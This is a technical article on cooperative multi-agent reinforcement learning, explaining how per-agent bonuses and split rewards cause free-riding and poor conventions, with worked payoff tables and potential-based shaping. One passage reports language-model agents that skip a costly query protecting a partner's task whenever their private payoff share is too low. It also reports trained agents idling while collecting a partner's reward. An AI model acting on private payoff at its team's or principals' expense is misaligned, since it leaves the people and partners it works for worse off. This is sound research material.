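# How per-agent bonuses cause free-riding and poor conventions in cooperative learning teams

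## Shared team rewards and per-agent bonuses

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do one task together. In the simplest version, every agent receives the same reward, a number that measures how well the team did. Designers often add a separate reward for each agent, because the team reward comes rarely and does not show which agents earned it. This per-agent bonus can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also make an agent better off leaving work to its teammates (free-riding) or keep the whole team in a stable but inferior way of working (a poor convention).

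### A kitchen with two cooks

Overcooked-AI, a common test environment for such teams, puts two agents in a small kitchen where they fetch ingredients, fill a pot and carry the finished soup to a serving counter. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, used episodes of 200 time steps. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions, stays put or handles an object. Both agents receive a reward of +20 when the team delivers a soup, and no other event earns a reward.

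The *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they hold, what is in the pots. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and a *joint policy* is the set of all the agents' policies. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, usually lies a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value in Urgun and Gungor's experiments, a soup that arrives 50 steps from now adds 20 × 0.99^50, or about 12.1. The expected return of a joint policy π is then

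J(π) = E[R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 + …],

where R_t is the team reward at step t.

Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses "cooperative" to mean that all agents share a single joint reward. Often each agent sees only part of the state, so its policy must rely on its past observations.

A more general model, the *stochastic game*, allows the agents' rewards to differ. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. A team is the special case in which all agents share one reward function R. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

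### Why an unshaped team starts without conflict

Suppose the team follows π, and agent i alone switches to another policy, which turns π into π'. Write J_i for agent i's own expected return. Since every agent receives R in full, J_i and J are the same quantity, and so

J_i(π') − J_i(π) = J(π') − J(π).

The left side is what the agent gains by deviating, and the right side is what the team gains. They are equal, so an agent can never gain by making the team worse off. Now take a joint policy π* that maximizes J. No agent can raise J by changing only its own policy, so π* is a Nash equilibrium. *Robust optimal policies for team Markov games* (2021) gives this result for teams that see the full state, and *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) calls such a best joint policy an "efficient" equilibrium. The argument also holds when agents don't see the full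 state, because it only compares joint policies that they can carry out.

A shared team reward prevents free-riding only if effort carries no penalty for the individual, which is rarely true in human teams because each worker bears their own tiredness. A learning agent has no such penalty unless the designer writes one into its reward.

A shared reward also reinforces work that brings no direct reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) describes a small environment in which visiting one location makes a reward available for agents to collect at another. An agent on its own gets zero for the visit, but an agent on a team can receive a reward for it because teammates share what they collect, so it learns to make the visit more often.

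None of this guarantees that the team finds π*. Suppose the kitchen is a ring-shaped corridor, and each cook learns to walk it either clockwise or anticlockwise. The serving counter is better placed for clockwise traffic. With invented numbers, the team reward for an episode might be:

| | Cook 2 clockwise | Cook 2 anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook 1 clockwise** | 160 | 0 |
| **Cook 1 anticlockwise** | 0 | 100 |

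Both cooks walking clockwise is the best outcome and an equilibrium. Both walking anticlockwise is also an equilibrium, because a cook that turns round alone meets its partner head-on, and the reward falls from 100 to 0. The cooks would have to switch together to reach the best outcome, and neither can learn from its own trial and error that doing so would increase the reward.

Each of the two is a *convention*, one of several stable ways for a team to coordinate. It persists because each agent's policy has adapted to what its teammates do. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a game in which two agents earn 2 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. The game has two equally good conventions, but the agents earn nothing if each follows a different one. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019)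 has an example closer to the ring, with a suboptimal equilibrium as well as the team-optimal one.

Learners do get stuck in practice. According to Devlin and Kudenko, agents that learn separately will reach some equilibrium given enough time, but it may not be the best one. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents played a repeated Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. In 90% of the baseline runs, both ended up hunting hare. The agents had separate payoffs, so they were not strictly a team, but both would have done better hunting stag.

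### Why designers add bonuses all the same

A shared reward can be very hard to learn from, even if it creates no conflict between agents.

One difficulty is that the reward is *sparse*. A cook that acts at random will almost never fetch, fill, wait, plate and deliver in the right order, and *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if random actions cannot reach a reward, the agent never gets a signal to start learning from. The problem is worse for teams. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) studies tasks that give a reward only when a minimum number of agents act together, with no feedback for partial progress. If three agents move at random and independently, and each is in the right place one time in twenty, all three are there together one time in 8,000.

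The other difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared result. A cook that stands in a corner while its teammate delivers a soup also receives +20, so its learning algorithm reinforces standing there. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call these spurious rewards. Their effects would tend to average out if the teammates' behavior stayed fixed, but the teammates are also learning, and in a larger team most rewards have little to do with any one agent.

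A bonus addresses both difficulties by paying an agent sooner, and for something closer to its own behaviour. Agent i then learns from

r_i = R + F_i,

where R is the team reward and F_i is the *agent-specific shaping*, an extra reward for agent i alone. F_i may be negative.

In the kitchen, F_i could be a small bonus when a cook reaches a situation it has seldom seen, to encourage exploring, or three points for the subtask of putting an onion in the pot. It could reward one cook for staying near the serving counter, so that the two take up different roles, or subtract a tenth of a point for each move, to save energy. Some bonuses are meant to assign credit directly. A difference reward, for instance, depends on how much worse the team would have done without the agent. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) trains individual rewards from a language model's rankings. In its rescue task,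 the resulting signal rewards an agent for turning towards the right target and penalises it for doing nothing useful while a teammate makes progress.

A reward for thrift or speed can be shared by the whole team. *s$^3$* (2026) trains a team of language-model agents and penalizes the team for the text it generates. A success gives a reward of 1 minus a quarter of the fraction of the token allowance that the team used, so a team that succeeds on half its allowance receives 0.875. A failure gives 0, however few tokens the team used. Every agent receives the same reward. Because the token penalty is part of R, each agent's gain still equals the team's gain. If each agent were penalized only for its own tokens, the penalty would be an F_i.

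The gains from a good bonus can be large. With the +20 alone, Urgun and Gungor's cooks delivered 1.60 soups per episode in a layout that forces them to hand ingredients to each other. With bonuses that a language model wrote as short programs, they delivered 5.15. In a ring-shaped layout, deliveries rose from under one soup to 7.65. (The paper prints a baseline of 0.15, but its baseline return of 13 and its "nearly 12-fold" gain both imply 0.65.) The gain was smaller in a cramped single room, from 7.40 to 9.40, where the sparse reward already worked tolerably. A search over two rounds of four candidates selected these bonuses for the highest team return after a short training run, so the results show what a well-chosen bonus can do but are little evidence about the average one. Urgun and Gungor warn that badly specified bonuses lead agents to hoard resources or put a subtask ahead of the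 team's goal. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), which gave simulated football players simple individual rewards to help them explore, likewise reports that these would cause degenerate behaviour if badly scaled.

The reason is visible in the equation for deviating. Let B_i(π) be the expected discounted sum of agent i's bonuses under π. Its return is now J_i(π) = J(π) + B_i(π), and its gain from a switch to π' is

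[J(π') − J(π)] + [B_i(π') − B_i(π)].

The first bracket is the team's gain, as before, and the second is a gain for the agent alone. When the second is larger than the team's loss, the agent gains from an action that hurts the team. For some bonuses, the second bracket is zero whatever the agent does. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ assigns a score to each state. But the form r_i = R + F_i does not guarantee that the second bracket is zero.

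### Three failures that look alike

Researchers often see an agent do little while its teammates work, and they describe this in overlapping terms. These terms cover different failures, and it matters which one is occurring because only some are related to bonuses.

An agent *free-rides* when it contributes less than the team needs because its own reward is higher if it leaves the work to others. This behavior comes from the incentives, and better learning makes it worse because a more capable learner discovers sooner that it can gain by doing less.

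A *lazy agent* is one that has learned to contribute little, whatever the cause. Sunehag and colleagues introduced the term and illustrated it with a two-player football team in which both players always receive the same reward, the number of goals the team scores. One player becomes the better scorer. The weaker player learns to stop shooting because its shots mostly waste chances, not because it is shirking, and so it never improves. Sunehag and colleagues also found that one agent was active and the other idle when a single central learner controlled both. A central learner has no other learner to leave the work to, so incentives cannot explain the idleness in that case.

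The warehouse agents in *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) look more like shirkers. One carried almost no boxes in an episode while still receiving the team reward, and the paper describes such agents as waiting for others to solve the task. However, because the reward was shared, that agent would have raised its own reward by delivering more boxes, if it could have. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) gives an explanation that fits better, that agents may become lazy because they fail to recognize whether they caused the reward.

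*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) further blurs the distinction by using "laziness" to mean that badly behaving agents collect rewards earned by others. Under a shared reward, every agent does this whether it is busy or idle, and doing so gives no agent a reason to be idle.

In a *poor convention*, finally, everyone may be hard at work. The two cooks going anticlockwise both deliver soup all day.

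Two questions separate the cases, at least on paper:

| | Could one agent alone raise the team's return? | Would its own return rise too? | Can it happen without bonuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-riding** | Yes | No | No |
| **Laziness from a poor learning signal** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Poor convention** | No, several must change together | Does not arise | Yes |

Real teams can mix free-riding and poor conventions. Two cooks may settle on a convention in which one does everything and the other would only get in the way by helping, which looks like laziness from outside. As the last column shows, idle agents and bad routines both occur without bonuses, so finding either in a team with bonuses does not show that the bonuses caused it. Establishing the cause requires training the same team on R alone for comparison, or using a game small enough to work out what each agent gains by deviating.

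*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, August 2026) is a review of reward schemes that change during training. In a short passage on teams, Bahrpeyma defines an agent's reward as the team reward plus an agent-specific term, and writes that arbitrary shaping of this kind "may alter strategic incentives, encourage free-riding, or stabilise undesirable conventions". Bahrpeyma makes this claim in one sentence and gives no example, calculation or experiment to support it. Bahrpeyma also warns that a team may appear to learn faster with bonuses because the bonuses have changed the game.

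The ring kitchen shows how that could happen. Suppose a bonus steers both cooks anticlockwise early on. Their deliveries rise quickly while the cooks on a team without the bonus are still bumping into each other, so the bonus looks successful in a short experiment. The team with the bonus then stays at 100, while the other team reaches 160 if it finds the clockwise route. Urgun and Gungor judge results by R alone, which prevents the bonus itself from counting as performance. That would not reveal this problem if training stopped before the slower team caught up.

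## How a bonus makes it pay to leave work to teammates

For a single decision, the equation for deviating reduces to a short deviation test. Agent i gains from a switch whenever

ΔR + ΔF_i > 0.

This is enough to build the example that Bahrpeyma's one-sentence warning lacks.

*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) proves a related result for agents that choose how much effort to put in. An equilibrium among self-interested agents is also best for the team exactly when, around that equilibrium, the private incentive to do slightly more or less agrees with the team's.

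### A game with work and a side task

Two agents each choose between working on the team's task and doing a side task, such as tidying a shelf. The team reward R depends only on how many of them work, and both agents receive it in full:

| Team reward R | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 does the side task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 10 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 does the side task** | 6 | 0 |

The first worker adds 6 and the second adds 4. Without a bonus, an agent always gains by working, so both work.

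Suppose each agent also gets a bonus b for doing the side task. Switching from work to the side task loses an agent 4 points of R if its teammate works and 6 if its teammate doesn't. If b is below 4, working is still the better choice in both cases, and the team still earns 10.

At b = 5 for agent 2 alone, the rewards are as follows, with agent 1's first in each cell:

| b = 5 for agent 2 only | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 does the side task |
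|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
| **Agent 1 does the side task** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |

Agent 1 still gains by working whatever agent 2 does. When agent 1 works, agent 2 gets 11 from the side task and 10 from working. In the only equilibrium, therefore, agent 1 works and agent 2 does the side task. R falls to 6, which leaves the team 4 points worse off than before even though agent 2 gains 1 point.

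Giving both agents the same bonus might look fairer, but it creates a contest over who works:

| b = 5 for both | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 does the side task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 10, 10 | 6, 11 |
| **Agent 1 does the side task** | 11, 6 | 5, 5 |

Each agent earns the most when it leaves the work to the other, but if the other isn't working, it gets 6 by working and only 5 by doing the side task too. There are therefore two equilibria in which one agent works and the other doesn't, each with R = 6. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent works with probability one half. Working then brings an average of 8 (10 or 6, equally often), and so does the side task (11 or 5), so neither agent can gain by changing how often it works. Both agents work a quarter of the time, exactly one works half the time, and neither works the remaining quarter, which gives an expected R of 5.5.

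For any b between 4 and 6, each agent works with probability (6 − b)/2 in the mixed equilibrium. Expected R is about 7.9 at b = 4.5 and about 2.9 at b = 5.5, so a modest increase in the bonus can reduce the team's expected output by more than half. In the lopsided equilibria, R is 6 throughout this range.

Above 6, nobody works:

| b = 7 for both | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 does the side task |
|---|---|---|
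| **Agent 1 works** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **Agent 1 does the side task** | 13, 6 | 7, 7 |

The side task now gives an agent a higher reward whether the other agent works (13 instead of 10) or not (7 instead of 6). Both agents therefore choose it and get 7 each when they could have had 10, and R is zero. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. If b rises above 10, each agent's own reward is higher when neither works than when both do. A designer who plotted only those rewards during training would see them improve while the team stopped doing its task.

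In this game, the team loses at most 4 points when one agent gets a bonus, however large, because the other agent keeps working. If both agents get the same bonus, the team can lose all 10 points.

The lopsided outcomes depend on the second worker adding less than the first. If the job is instead carrying a heavy table, R might be 10 with two workers, 2 with one and 0 with none. The thresholds are then 8 when the teammate works and 2 when it doesn't, so at b = 5 both working is an equilibrium, and so is neither working. Neither agent leaves the work to the other in these equilibria, but the team may settle into the poor convention where neither works.

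The Overcooked bonuses in *ROTATE* (2025) are well below such thresholds once the team can deliver soup. They are 0.1 for picking up an onion, 0.5 for putting it in the pot, 0.1 for picking up a plate and 1.0 for taking the soup out of the pot, compared with the usual 20 for a delivered dish. A three-onion soup therefore earns 2.9 points in bonuses, and a cook would need 200 onion pickups to make up for one lost delivery.

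Early in training there is no such margin. The threshold is what an agent's work adds given what its teammates do *now*, and if the team never completes a soup, more work on the main task adds nothing, so any bonus outweighs it. A bonus is meant to attract beginners to a useful subtask in this way, and it does harm only if the subtask still earns more reward than the main task after the team has learned to finish the job. *ARMS* (2026) includes in its definition of reward shaping a variant where the shaping term replaces the original reward instead of adding to it. This variant has no margin either, because removing R from the agents' rewards lowers the threshold in the work game from 4 to 0.

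How evenly agents collect bonuses doesn't show whether a team has this problem. Urgun and Gungor compute a "payoff imbalance" for each reward program, which is 0 when all agents collect equal bonuses and close to 1 when one agent collects everything. In the work game with b = 5 for agent 2 alone, the imbalance is 1 and R is 6. With b = 7 for both agents, each collects 7, so the imbalance is 0, but R is also 0. However, Urgun and Gungor use the imbalance only as feedback for the language model. They select programs by team reward, so they would reject one that leaves R at 0.

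### Penalties for effort

A penalty for working has the same effect as a bonus for not working. If each agent that works loses 5 points, instead of each agent that doesn't work gaining 5, every payoff is 5 points lower than in the table with the bonus. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so the equilibria do too. With a penalty below 4, both agents work. A penalty between 4 and 6 produces the contest over who works, and with one above 6, neither agent works.

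Whether that is a failure depends on what the penalty represents. If it represents electricity worth 5 points that each worker uses, the designer should judge the team by R minus the total penalty. The team then scores 10 − 10 = 0 with two workers, 6 − 5 = 1 with one and 0 with none, so having only one agent work is the best outcome. If the designer made up the penalty to stop agents from wandering about, R is the right measure and the team has lost 4 points.

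The same holds for any single joint decision in which only the cost of its own action is subtracted from each agent's reward. When agent i switches, nobody else's cost changes, so its gain, ΔR − Δc_i, equals the change in the team's total, which is R minus the sum of all agents' costs. If the costs are accurate, then an agent that gains by shirking is doing what the designer should want. In a longer task, the agent's gain can differ from the change in the total, because its switch may force the others to move more, and the cost of their moves isn't subtracted from its reward.

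A potential game is one in which a single quantity tracks every agent's gain from switching. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a many-step version in which agents that learn separately by policy gradient (small adjustments towards higher reward) provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium they reach may be a poor one. In the work game at b = 5, every equilibrium has a lower R than the team would earn without bonuses.

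Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games of this kind, with a shared reward and a private penalty for each player. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target that requires a total force of ā. Both lose ½(a_1 + a_2 − ā)² for missing the target, and each also loses ½a_i² for its own force. A robot stops adding force when any more would raise its effort penalty by as much as it lowers the penalty for missing, which happens when a_i = ā − a_1 − a_2. Each robot then pushes with ā/3, so together they supply two thirds of the force needed. This is a failure if the object has to reach the target, but it is the best compromise between accuracy and the two robots' energy if energy really matters as much as it does in these formulas.

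Their other small example is closer to the work game. The shared reward is 1 if at least one of two players collaborates and 0 if neither does, and each player who collaborates loses 0.4. A collaborator therefore always gets 0.6, while a defector gets 1 if the partner collaborates and 0 otherwise. There are again two equilibria in which only one player collaborates, and a mixed one in which each player collaborates 60% of the time and the expected shared reward is 0.84.

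Qu and colleagues define free-riding as a difference between the effort costs that the two players bear, so an outcome in which one player works and the other idles counts as free-riding. But one worker is enough for the team to earn its maximum of 1, so the idle player doesn't reduce the team's reward. This division of labor does harm only when the players change partners, because two idle players from different teams earn 0 together.

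### Bonuses for a state that any teammate can bring about

Some bonuses reward a situation, such as a clean floor, an open door or a full pot, rather than an action. If all agents receive the same amount, the bonus works like a second team reward. It may lead the team to pursue the wrong goal, but it gives no agent an incentive to leave the job to a teammate.

The conflict appears when whoever does the shared job gives up some of their own reward. Suppose two cooks each get 4 points if the floor is clean, plus a personal bonus for chopping. Sweeping takes time away from chopping, so the sweeper loses 3 points of bonus and comes out 1 point ahead, while the other cook gains 4. Each cook does best if the other sweeps, though sweeping is still better than leaving the floor dirty. If the sweeper would lose 5 points instead of 3, neither cook sweeps, even though a clean floor would give them 8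 points between them.

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) reported a similar effect in a simulated orchard with berries of five colors. Berries ripen faster as more of the bushes share one color. Any agent can replant bushes to increase that share, but it loses harvesting time while everyone benefits from the faster ripening. In the relevant setting, all agents had the same tastes, so they did not disagree about which color was best. The experiment compared populations that started with bushes of one color with populations that started with an even mix. Those that started with the mix never reached a single color. Once the berries ripened fast enough, each agent did better by harvesting while others planted than by replanting more bushes itself.

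The comparison is useful because it shows that the agents fell short of an outcome that would have been better for all of them. But they were not a team with a shared reward. Each agent harvested for itself, and planting was discouraged because it took time away from harvesting, not because of a bonus that the experimenters could remove.

### Splitting the team reward

Dividing R among the agents, instead of giving each of them all of it, is enough to cause free-riding even without a bonus.

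Economists call this *moral hazard in teams*, after a 1982 article. Suppose an effort earns a team of four 12 points but loses the agent who makes it 5, leaving the team 7 points better off overall. If the four share the 12 points equally, the agent gets only 3 and loses 5, so it does better by shirking. More generally, an agent with share α makes an effort that adds ΔY to the team's output only if αΔY exceeds the agent's loss, c, while the team benefits whenever ΔY exceeds c.

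Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that preventing free-riding requires sharing rules that do not balance the budget, meaning that they don't pay out exactly what the team produces. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that no rule that always pays out the whole output can make the best level of effort an equilibrium. The proof assumes that one can observe only total output, not who worked, and that output and the cost of effort change smoothly with effort.

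In the example above, an agent will shirk unless its pay falls by at least 5 when output falls by 12. Nobody can tell who shirked, so the pay of all four must fall by at least 5, or 20 in total. But a rule that pays out everything can take away only the 12 points that were lost. The equal split would be enough if the effort cost 3 or less. In Border's smooth version, this exception never applies, because at the best level of effort, a little more effort costs exactly as much as it produces. Deterring n agents therefore takes n times the lost output.

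The remedy is to withhold everyone's bonus when output falls short. With four agents whose efforts are each worth 12, full output is 48. Each agent receives 6 if output reaches 48 and nothing otherwise. An agent that shirks saves 5 in effort but loses the 6, so everyone working is now an equilibrium. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone loses 5 in effort and still gets nothing. Holmstrom sees running such a scheme as a reason to have a principal, someone outside the team who keeps what the workers do not receive. He suggests that this gives firms that partly separate ownership from labor an advantage over partnerships.

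A designer of learning agents can avoid this problem more easily, because reward is only a number and can add up to more than the effort is worth. The usual team setup gives 12 points to each of the four agents, 48 in all, for an effort worth 12. Each agent then gains 12 points from an effort that costs it 5, so it works. A designer can accidentally bring the problem back by dividing the reward by the number of agents, to keep its scale constant, while leaving each agent's effort cost at full size. In the example, an agent would then work only if its effort cost less than 3 points, instead of 12. Dividing the effort cost by four as well would leave the agent's choice unchanged.

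*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of environments for agents that both cooperate and compete, includes a formula for how much each of n agents contributes when they share their output:

a = (ωβ / nc)^(1/(1−β)).

Here ω scales the output, c is the cost of a unit of effort, and β, between 0 and 1, is higher when returns diminish more slowly. With β = 0.7, the exponent is 3.33, so dividing by n = 4 inside the brackets cuts the contribution by a factor of about 100. (The paper gives the equilibrium contribution for four agents as about 3.53 with ω = 25 and c = 1, but its own formula gives about 137. The effect of n is the same either way.) When returns diminish slowly, an equal split can therefore reduce effort by much more than it reduces each agent's share.

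The cleanest test of the private-share condition uses language models. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had a model choose between a local task that gave it a reward of 0.35 and a query that subtracted k from its reward but uncovered a hazard in a partner's task. Scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded if the model made the query and failed otherwise. Success was always worth 1 in total, of which the model received α. The model therefore earned more by making the query only if α was above 0.35 + k. With an equal split (α = 0.5), it earned more by querying at k = 0.10 but not at k = 0.20, although in both cases the team gained far more than k.

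Malenfant varied α and k separately, over nine values of k. Three of the five models started making the query at close to the predicted share. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the query when doing so would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and always made it when doing so would have raised its payoff by 0.05. Between the same two conditions, Nemotron-3 Ultra went from 0 queries in 405 decisions to 404 in 405. The third model, Claude Opus 4.8, still made the query in 46% of the cases over the whole experiment where doing so lowered its own payoff. Claude Fable 5 made it in 98% of such cases, even though it correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. In some of their written reasons, models acknowledged the private loss and gave priority to keeping the partner safe.

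This isolates the effect of the incentive, since the partners' behavior could not change. But the models got the payoffs from a prompt instead of learning them from reward over many episodes. The result therefore shows that some agents respond to a private share much as Holmstrom's theory predicts, but it doesn't show that training on a private share produces idle agents.

### Rewarding one player for the other's success

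A bonus might also reward an agent when a teammate does well, in the hope of making the agent more helpful. If only one agent has such a bonus, the other may take advantage of that agent's helpfulness.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports a case in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two small language models. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. In one variant, the experimenters gave player 1 the *sum* of both payoffs as its reward, while player 2 kept its own:

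| Player 1 gets the sum | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Player 1 now gains by cooperating whatever player 2 does, and player 2 still gains by defecting. A footnote reports that the equilibrium moved to player 1 cooperating and player 2 defecting. Under the original payoffs, that outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 4. The footnote gives no figures from the runs, but the result follows from the payoffs.

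The experimenters instead set player 1's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 and left its other payoffs unchanged. They also trained player 1 to influence how player 2 learned. With that reward, every run ended in mutual cooperation, probably because player 1 still got less for cooperating with a defector (0) than for defecting too (1), so it could make its cooperation depend on player 2's. Under the summed reward, player 1 had no reason to defect.

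If *both* players receive the sum, the problem disappears. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out, they then have a common payoff, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. With the numbers above, each gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does.

The two models were not a team, since they were playing the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which the players' interests partly conflict. A team that shares the reward R starts in the position that the two-sided sum creates. But the work game with a bonus for agent 2 alone has the same pattern. Agent 1 works no matter what, so agent 2 can collect its bonus without risking the 6 points from agent 1's work.

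### Experiments with effort costs

Qu and colleagues ran the largest relevant experiment outside language models, using a small version of Overcooked on a five-by-five grid with two agents, two onion sources and a pot. Both agents receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot. Only the agent that moves loses 0.2 points per move, and the penalty for a collision is 2 points. Both agents can see everything relevant to the task, including their two positions, what each is carrying and which onions are available.

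Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs for about two million steps each with independent PPO, in which each agent runs its own copy of a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They report that training always ended with one agent that avoided moving and collected the reward from its partner's work. When they paired agents from different runs, a worker and an idle agent could do well together but two idle agents could not, so the grid of results looked like a checkerboard.

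Qu and colleagues then trained another 30 pairs with a risk-averse method. During training, each agent plays with an adversary instead of its real partner. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward while staying close to what the real partner would do. Because the adversary may stop working, an agent that relies on its partner to do the work does badly. Both agents in these pairs worked, and they earned more than the ordinary pairs. They also did about as well with agents they hadn't trained with as with their own partners. When Qu and colleagues varied the strength of the risk aversion, they found no idle agents above a certain level. For simple two-player games, they also prove that enough risk aversion rules out any given difference between the players' effort costs.

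It is not obvious from the rewards that the movement penalty caused the idleness, though Qu and colleagues describe the setup as a social dilemma in which each agent has an incentive to avoid effort. An onion that reaches the pot earns each agent 11 points in total, and even a round trip of 20 moves deducts only 4, so an idle agent that added one more onion would come out 7 points ahead. Under the deviation test, idleness is the better choice only if the second cook adds very little, perhaps because it would take onions that its partner was about to fetch, or block the way and cause collisions. If both agents earn more when both work, the idle one may be stuck in a poor convention that the two would have to change together.

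The costs were also the same under both training methods, so they cannot by themselves have made idleness inevitable. Qu and colleagues varied risk aversion and the amount of random exploration but did not run the same kitchen without the movement cost, so their experiment compares ways of learning rather than reward schemes.

Their second environment, Tag, adds to the doubt. Two chasers try to catch a runner and share a reward of 1 whenever either touches it. The description mentions no cost for moving, yet Qu and colleagues report that the standard learners' policies "often encode free-riding". The standard pairs did slightly better than the risk-averse ones against the runner they had trained with, but much worse with new partners or a new runner. If the chasers share their entire reward, neither can gain by withholding effort that the team needs, so something other than an effort cost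 must have made them passive.

A poor learning signal could also explain the inactivity, as with the football player that stopped shooting. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) links such inactivity to agents that see only part of the situation. The agents in the small kitchen saw everything, but a beginner that loses 2 points each time it bumps into a competent partner might still learn to stay out of the way. In a table of which agents moved, this would look the same as free-riding.

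No published training experiment appears to change only the size of a private bonus or effort penalty and then measure how much each agent works. The kitchen would suit such an experiment well. One could train 30 pairs at each of several movement penalties, including zero, and check whether idleness appears at the threshold calculated from the rewards. One could also freeze the working partner, retrain the idle agent alone, and measure how working changes the team's reward and the agent's own. This would distinguish free-riding from poor learning and from a poor convention.

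## Bonuses that cannot change the equilibria: potential-based shaping

A private bonus causes free-riding when the total an agent collects depends on how it behaves. Potential-based shaping makes that total the same for every policy. The designer gives each state s a score Φ_i(s), called its *potential*, and at every step pays agent i

F_i = γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s),

where s is the state before the step and s' the state after it. Roughly, the agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

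Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this form in 1999 for a single learning agent. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the failures that motivated it. A simulated cyclist with a bonus for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived. A football robot with a bonus for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. Both agents could collect the same bonus repeatedly because no later penalty cancelled it.

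### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T. Agent i's discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ_i(s_1) − Φ_i(s_0)] + γ[γΦ_i(s_2) − Φ_i(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ_i(s_3) − Φ_i(s_2)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ_i(s_1). The second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ_i(s_1), so the two cancel. The potential of every later state cancels in the same way, except the last, which leaves

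γ^TΦ_i(s_T) − Φ_i(s_0).

If the task ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. If it never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, the total is −Φ_i(s_0).

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let a cook's potential be 2 when it is empty-handed, 5 when it holds an onion, 10 once the onion is in the pot and 0 at the end of the episode. A cook that picks up an onion, puts it in the pot and then reaches the end gets bonuses of 2.5, 4 and −10. Their discounted sum is 2.5 + 3.6 − 8.1 = −2. A cook that stands still for all three steps gets −0.2, −0.2 and −2, and the discounted sum is again −0.2 − 0.18 − 1.62 = −2.

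In the equation for deviating, B_i(π) is therefore −Φ_i(s_0) for every policy, and the second bracket, B_i(π') − B_i(π), is zero. (If the starting state is random, B_i is an average over starting states, which no policy can influence.)

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result from one agent to many in 2011. If the teammates' policies stay fixed, shaping subtracts the same Φ_i(s_0) from the return of every policy open to agent i, so its best response doesn't change. This holds for each agent, so the Nash equilibria don't change either. Since the argument doesn't depend on how one agent's bonus relates to another's, each agent may have its own potential, or the designer may shape only one agent.

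The result is stronger for a team that shares R. Agent i's return is J(π) − Φ_i(s_0), so changing its policy changes its own return by exactly as much as the team's. An agent cannot gain by leaving work to its teammates, just as in a team without bonuses. Devlin and Kudenko add that the potential can depend on what an agent observes instead of on the full state. The cancellation works for any sequence of scores, as long as each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

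The bonuses can still help an agent learn, because they arrive early. The cook in the example gets 2.5 as soon as it picks up the onion, and the deduction comes only later. Ideally, the potential of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on at an equilibrium. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) shows that the expected immediate reward, bonus included, is then enough to rank the agent's actions. In practice the designer has to guess these returns, because knowing them would mean having already solved the game.

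### The work game with a potential

To apply a potential to the work game, we need to add a step. Suppose both agents first choose a task and then receive R when the episode ends. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Agent 2 has a potential of 5 while it is at the side task and 0 otherwise, including at the end. It gets 5 when it starts the side task and loses 5 when the episode ends.

If agent 1 works, agent 2's total reward is:

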